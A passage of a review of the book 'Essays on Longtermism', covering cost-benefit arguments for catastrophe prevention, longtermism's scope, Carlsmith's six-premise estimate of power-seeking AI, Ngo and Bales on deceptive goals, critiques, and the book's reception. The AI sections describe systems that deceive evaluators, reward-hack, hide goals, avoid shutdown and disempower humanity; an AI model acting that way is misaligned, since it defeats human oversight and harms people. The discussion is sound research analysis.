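The equal-proportion assumption matters because many disasters would kill people but leave most farmland usable. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, though a city, unlike the world as a whole, can attract people from elsewhere. Alexandrie and Eden show that recovery is not guaranteed, but they do not show that it is unlikely. If full recovery and a permanent proportional loss each had a 50% chance, the expected ratio would be 0.5. Preventing extinction would still do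 twice as much long-term good per present life protected, a much smaller advantage than longtermists usually claim.

### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing global catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, the standard government test that compares a policy's cost with what its benefits are worth to people alive now. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The figures here come from their forthcoming version of the chapter.

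They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, so the risk of catastrophe is 17 per cent. If that risk is constant over the century, it is about 1.85 per cent per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so each American's risk of dying in one is at least five-ninths of 1.85 per cent, or 1.03 per cent per decade. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the average to about 1 per cent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

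Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They list costs totalling about $320 billion and allow for $400 billion. They assume that the programme would reduce the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley put a dollar value on saving lives using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley start with the bottom of the department's range.

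| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (0.1 × 5/9) | 0.055 percentage points |
| Lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of this that goes to Americans alive today (80 per cent) | about $517 billion |

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost even if we count only living Americans. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

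The result depends on the assumed reduction in risk. The 17 per cent estimate does not appear in the table and only helps to make that reduction plausible. Shulman and Thornley defend the reduction by imagining a great many worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more space. The programme would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the decade's total, which seems a modest requirement. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of the risk, which seems a lot to expect from one country.

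The case looks stronger if we divide the budget by type of risk. About $300 billion of the listed cost is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue for that part separately. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. At the values in the table, the remaining measures, which cost about $20 billion and address nuclear war and AI, would pay for themselves if they cut the risk by 0.003 percentage points, although experts disagree about which nuclear policies would help.

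### Does longtermism ask too much of voters?

Shulman and Thornley prefer this test partly because they think a well-known longtermist argument "overshoots". The argument holds that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, which implies that a government should demand huge sacrifices from its citizens for a tiny reduction in existential risk. It might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It might fund this by raising consumption taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks, but voters would not keep such a government in office.

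Ord disagreed in an online discussion of the chapter. He argued that believing people matter equally whenever they live does not commit us to unlimited sacrifice, any more than believing they matter equally wherever they live does. A longtermist can accept limits on what a state may force people to give up, and can consider what is politically feasible. Ord's long-term spending target was about 1 per cent of gross world product.

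The reply was that the objection applies only to the argument from the enormous number of possible future people. Other longtermist arguments may avoid overshooting, but they don't establish how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. Ord seems right about longtermism in general, since someone can accept axiological strong longtermism without thinking that the state may impose whatever is best. But a finance ministry needs a funding threshold, and cost-benefit analysis supplies one.

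Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that the best measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway and that further measures would add little. For example, if an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of leading to existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

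The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild. These would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. They argue that longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but should not lobby for spending beyond what citizens are willing to pay, even in private.

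### How far longtermism reaches

Greaves and Tarsney take the standard case for longtermism as given and ask how many interventions, decisions and resources it covers. Under what they call minimal longtermism, a few kinds of decision-maker should put significantly more money and work, perhaps less than 2 per cent of world GDP, into reducing risks from dangerous technology. Under expansive longtermism, many different projects would greatly improve the far future, long-term effects matter most in nearly all decisions, and this would remain true even if we spent over half of world GDP on the far future.

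They find that most projects with a fairly robust longtermist case reduce technological risks, directly or through measures such as better health systems and less conflict between great powers. Settling space and investing money for future altruists to spend are plausible additions. They are much less sure about trying to improve humanity's values, which Browning and Veit expect to achieve the most for animals. People have been trying to change one another's values for thousands of years, in competing directions, and there is no clear reason to expect a success to last.

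Some decisions offer no obvious way to help the far future. A transport minister cannot give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, and someone choosing breakfast cannot choose an arms treaty instead. An expansive longtermist could reply that a good breakfast makes us more productive, which slightly raises economic growth and so might slightly affect the far future. If enough people are still to come, that effect could outweigh the taste of the food. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive.

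Thorstad gives three reasons to doubt it. Very large long-term effects may be so improbable that they add little to an action's expected value. Possible good and bad effects partly cancel out. People can also choose only among options they have thought of. Some longtermists have suggested that the main benefit of preventing childhood blindness could be its effect on the far future, but a child whose sight is saved might grow up to fight climate change or to pollute heavily. There may be seventeen particular children whose treatment would change history for the better, but no donor could identify them.

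Thorstad thinks that the Space Guard Survey, which looks for large asteroids near Earth, largely avoids these problems. It cost $70 million and found about 95 per cent of those over a kilometre wide. The working paper puts the survey's cost at about $7 per future life, assuming 10¹³ future people, one large impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact causes extinction. But multiplying these figures gives about $42,000 per life. The $7 figure seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. The survey would still cost less per life than malaria nets, at $4,000, if there were more than about 10¹⁴ future people. Most longtermist estimates are above that number, but the most cautious one is not.

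How much the world should spend on reducing existential risk depends on how fast the returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney illustrate this with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. They assume the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk. If an extra dollar spent on this does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, the best level of spending is about 0.25 per cent of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71 per cent, which leaves each person around $3,570 a year to live on. They say longtermists hold views across this whole range.

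This bears on Shulman and Thornley's claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much as a longtermist policy. Their programme costs about $40 billion a year. If returns are logarithmic, raising spending from $1 billion to $40 billion would bring only about a third of the benefit of raising it to 71 per cent of world GDP. The logarithmic model is doubtful at such extreme spending, and returns may fall faster, as in the pathogen example. Shulman and Thornley's claim depends on how fast returns fall, and neither chapter has good evidence on that.

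### What citizens might accept

Future people cannot vote, so governments have little incentive to serve them. John proposes a series of assemblies, each judged by its successors, so that members have a reason to care how their decisions turn out. But the judges would live fairly soon afterwards, so the series can protect people in the distant future only if each assembly expects the next one to care about those who come later.

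Martínez and Winter use surveys to study the intuitive appeal of legal protection for future generations. Shulman and Thornley need people to be willing to pay for such protection, which is different from supporting it in principle. They are optimistic that people can be persuaded, and cite a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

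In the book, Schubert, Caviola, Savulescu and Faber ask whether people favour their own group less when they think about the distant future. They describe four studies in the *Summary thread*. In one, Americans chose between a charity for their compatriots and a global charity for whoever needed the money most. Participants were more likely to prioritise the global charity the further in the future the beneficiaries lived.

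One explanation is that people doubt the United States will still exist. The researchers therefore asked some participants to assume that it would, either 5 or 500 years from now. This weakened the effect but did not remove it. In another study, distance in time also reduced favouritism towards people's local communities, families and descendants. The last study found that people who favour compatriots over foreigners also tend to favour present people over future ones.

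Schubert and colleagues suggest that national borders seem less important when everyone concerned is far away in time. They say longtermism might make people more cosmopolitan, but that their findings cannot establish this. Participants in the charity studies chose between two groups living at the same time, so the results do not show whether anyone would accept higher taxes now to help either group.

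## The AI and economics chapters, and what readers made of the book

Three chapters cover subjects that changed quickly between writing and publication. Two are about AI systems that might seek power over people, and the third is about why academic economists do so little research on the far future.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith argues in six steps that AI could permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The chapter is Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), cut to less than half its length. The chapter's premises, as reproduced in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), match the report's. The probabilities below come from the report, and the chapter's may differ.

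Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and their models of the world represent fairly accurately what power over people would make possible.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true |
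|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | see below |
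| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | see below |
| All six | about 5% |

The first four probabilities multiply to 13.5 per cent, so an overall probability of about 5 per cent means the last two multiply to roughly 37 per cent.

Carlsmith thinks the third premise is more likely to be false than true. A system has to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one, and developers can limit what it can do. Ordinary testing should expose many problems, and companies have reasons to avoid releasing a dangerous product. But a system might behave well only until release, or a company might overestimate its control over a very profitable system. If the third premise is true, he thinks the fourth is likely, because less careful developers will take the risk and pressure others to follow.

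The fifth premise could hold even if no single AI ruled the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them, though no single human rules the world. People might well contain the early failures and then tighten the rules, as several countries did after nuclear accidents. This could fail if AI development becomes too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, or if safe systems cost more and cautious developers fall behind. On the sixth premise, Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, but wants humanity to choose this knowingly.

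Carlsmith calls the overall estimate "highly-unstable" and gives several reasons to distrust it. Someone reluctant to give any premise a very high probability will get a lower total simply by adding premises. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises are false, so the figure is a lower bound. On the other hand, detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people Carlsmith discusses the subject with are already worried about it. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

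### What faster progress does to the estimate

The first premise now looks well over 65 per cent likely. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in its next update.

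An AI that can replace software engineers may not have all three of Carlsmith's properties, but mid-2028 is more than 40 years before the deadline. Setting the first premise to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged only raises the total from 5 to about 8 per cent, and setting the second to 100 per cent as well raises it to about 10 per cent. Someone can therefore accept very short timelines and still think the risk is fairly low, or reject them and think it is high.

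The later premises partly depend on timing, though. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and that rapid advances would leave less time to correct failures. If short timelines also raised the probability of the third premise from 40 to 60 per cent, the total would be around 14 per cent. To judge whether that adjustment is right, we need evidence about how AI systems acquire their goals, which forecasts of when AI will arrive don't provide.

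### How training could produce deceptive systems

Ngo and Bales's chapter is about misaligned goals, which they define as goals that are undesirable from a human perspective. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how such goals could arise in systems trained much as today's are.

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing goals into them, and training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. If people reward work that looks good, a capable system may learn to deceive them, because deception sometimes scores higher than honest work. It may also learn goals that were correlated with reward during training and keep pursuing them in new situations. In the last step, the system seeks power to achieve those goals.

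Small examples of the first two steps already exist. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

The last step relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. Thorstad reports that Ngo and Bales also say dangerous goals may be hard to detect, since advanced systems are difficult to interpret and one with such goals would have a reason to hide them.

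### Would such systems really take over?

Thorstad, though an editor of the book, does not think either AI chapter makes its case. Thorstad argues that showing power is useful for many goals does not show that a system would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter.

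Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. But a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. The argument requires systems that give very little weight to avoiding the disempowerment of people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs the harm. Thorstad thinks the known examples of misalignment fall far short of this, and many of them involve very simple agents.

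Thorstad argues that language models understand ordinary morality much better than those agents did. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence against Ngo and Bales, because a deceptive system would give the same answer. A better test would be to observe what systems do when they can act and have no reason to think anyone is watching. Thorstad may also ask for more than Carlsmith needs, by looking for reasons to think that a wide range of AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns only some systems, and the fifth concerns their combined effect. Many systems that each took a little power could leave people with almost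 none.

Still, Thorstad is right that we cannot learn from the bucket and key examples how strong a future system's unwanted goals would be. Other researchers have tried to fill this gap by proving mathematically that keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown, serves most possible goals. Thorstad argues that these theorems do not establish catastrophic power-seeking either, a criticism he also makes in a GPI working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

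### Why economists stay away

In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, the working-paper version of their chapter, Noy and Noy (2022) ask why economists have contributed so little to longtermist research. The profession might seem well placed to study, for example, how competition between AI developers affects safety. Noy and Noy blame what the economist George Akerlof calls a bias towards "hardness". Economists prefer equations to prose and statistics to interviews, and they would rather prove what caused something than describe it or forecast what comes next.

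Almost every academic paper in economics is a mathematical theory, a statistical estimate of one thing's effect on another, or a model that combines the two. The statistical papers usually need very large datasets, most of which start in the 1980s or 1990s and cover rich countries. A study of how to govern advanced AI might instead combine expert forecasts, history and some theory, and few leading journals would publish it. Tenure depends largely on publishing in five journals, so Noy and Noy consider longtermist research a bad career move for a doctoral student who wants an academic job.

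Noy and Noy use climate change to show what this does to research. An influential model by William Nordhaus puts the share of world output lost to warming at 0.00236 times the square of the warming in degrees, so three degrees would cost about 2 per cent of output and six degrees about 8.5 per cent. The formula treats 0.00236 as certain and leaves out any small chance of far worse damage, which is what longtermists worry about most. Experts could estimate that chance, but Noy and Noy say economists refuse to use such subjective evidence.

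Economists who studied AI mostly looked at jobs, inequality and earlier waves of automation. Some prominent economists had written about AI that transforms the whole economy, but as of 2022 every paper Noy and Noy cite on this was either unpublished or a book chapter.

Noy and Noy don't want economists to give up rigour, which makes economists less likely than other social scientists to mistake correlation for cause. They also think economic theory already handles some long-term questions well, such as how much each generation should save for the next. Alexandrie and Eden's work with fertility models seems to be another example. Economics falls short on practical questions where the evidence is poor and the answer matters a great deal.

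Other possible explanations are that most economists have not heard of longtermism, or that they study what governments and the World Bank will pay for. Noy and Noy accept that both matter, and that interest from policymakers contributed to the surge of pandemic research in 2020 and 2021. But they think most economists would rather have a paper in a top-five journal than a large grant. They suggest starting with the senior people who edit journals and influence hiring, because the profession is so centralised that change is more likely to come from the top. Many economists might welcome such a change, since a majority in one survey wanted more interdisciplinary and riskier research.

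In the *Summary thread* in September 2025, Shakked Noy compared the argument with what had happened since and thought the chapter had "held up pretty well". Noy wrote that research on AI had grown enormously since the release of ChatGPT, but that most of it was still backward-looking or short-term. Noy noted some useful longer-term work and an upcoming conference on the economics of transformative AI, but saw no sign of change in the top journals. This is an author's impression, not a count of papers. Three years is also a short test, since a paper can take that long to get from first draft to a leading journal.

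### Reviews and the search for new ideas

B.V.E. Hyde, who reviewed *Essays on Longtermism* for the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, had already criticised longtermism in print. *The Problem with Longtermism* (Hyde, 2023) begins with Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that for any world of immensely happy people there is a better one with far more people whose lives are barely worth living.

Many other responses appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can. Its staff and the book's editors ran an essay competition there, and EA Forum's *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025) lists the results. On 18 October 2025, a member called OscarD asked in a post whether longtermist ideas are getting harder to find. OscarD imagined advising the head of a large longtermist organisation, looked for ideas in the book that were both new and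 important enough to change what the organisation does, and found surprisingly few.

OscarD read part of every chapter and sorted the chapters into three groups. Some restated well-known ideas, 12 started from moral or factual assumptions that OscarD doesn't share, and 13 were interesting but of little practical use. OscarD didn't comment individually on five chapters, including Carlsmith's and Ngo and Bales's, apparently because they belonged to the first group. Häggström's chapter on timing came closest to meeting OscarD's standard. OscarD also liked Noy and Noy's chapter, but didn't think it made a case for spending charitable money on reforming economics, which would take too long if advanced AI is near.

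The test is unfair to the 12 chapters with different assumptions. A reader who sets aside every chapter that challenges the usual longtermist assumptions will find few surprises. OscarD, for example, has little sympathy for views that reject aggregation and dismisses Curran's chapter for that reason. But if Curran is right, an organisation that adds up tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people should change most of what it does.

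Some of OscarD's specific objections are stronger. OscarD points out that members of John's assemblies might rate their predecessors generously and trust their successors to do the same. The judgements would then give nobody a reason to plan well. OscarD also argues, against Browning and Veit, that if conscious digital minds become common, they will vastly outnumber animals, so even a modest chance of this would make animals a small share of the future minds we should expect.

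OscarD's best explanation for the lack of new ideas is that such books exist to make a field academically respectable, so that young scholars can build careers in it. A commenter agreed, adding that important new arguments that meet academic standards are much harder to find than merely publishable ones. This seems plausible, since the book's best-known chapters had circulated for years.

### The essay competition

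The competition received 67 entries, according to *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners* (13 November 2025). The six judges included all three editors, plus MacAskill and Vivalt, who wrote chapters. Entrants were therefore criticising the judges' own work, but the judges still gave first prize to an essay that rejects a common assumption behind longtermist calculations.

In that essay, Aaron Bergman argues that no amount of happiness can make up for some extreme suffering. Utilitarians often treat welfare as a single scale on which enough pleasure cancels any pain, but he argues that utilitarianism does not require this. As suffering gets worse, the happiness needed to compensate for it may rise faster and faster, until no finite amount is enough. If he is right, longtermists should worry less about making the future large and happy and more about preventing terrible suffering from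 becoming permanent. This view has its own problem with fanaticism, since even a minuscule chance of such suffering could outweigh any amount of happiness.

Two essays shared second place. Arepo's compares non-renewable resources to low-hanging fruit that has already been picked. If civilisation collapsed, the survivors would have to rebuild with less fuel and poorer ores. They would take longer to get through the dangerous stages of technological development, and civilisation might collapse again, so one collapse could destroy almost as much of humanity's potential as extinction. This adds to Alexandrie and Eden's doubts about treating extinction as a special case. Their ratio would be 1.8 for a disaster that killed half of humanity and prevented 90 per cent of future lives, compared with 1 for extinction.

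David Goodman's essay recommends recording information that will otherwise vanish, such as the genomes of species about to die out. Each record might do only a little good a year, but could go on doing so for a very long time. In Ord's terms this would be a gain. Unlike most discoveries, it passes the contingency test, since nobody can later recover a genome that has been lost completely.

Other entries were more critical of the book. Mayank Kejriwal objected that Carlsmith analyses how AI could ruin the future but neglects how it could greatly improve it. Those potential benefits matter to anyone deciding whether to build advanced AI, but they don't affect Carlsmith's estimate of the risk. Fr Peter Wyg, whose entry had 92 points from forum readers to Bergman's 81, argued that the book neglects the difficulties of winning over the general public. Wyg accepted that the book was not meant for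 that audience. But Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay, so at least one of the book's proposals depends on public support.

Jim Buhler's entry is about unawareness, which means not having thought of some things that might happen. Buhler doubts that Greaves and MacAskill's catch-all possibility solves the problem, since it is far from clear how anyone could give it a non-arbitrary value. Some longtermists hope to avoid the problem by keeping humanity's options open, so that better-informed people can decide later. Buhler argues that this also fails, because keeping options open has effects that nobody has thought of. Buhler considers two ways of saving some form of longtermism by relaxing its moral assumptions, and finds serious limits to both. But malaria nets have unknown long-run effects too, so unawareness gives us no reason to prefer them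 to longtermist projects unless we can justify leaving those effects out.
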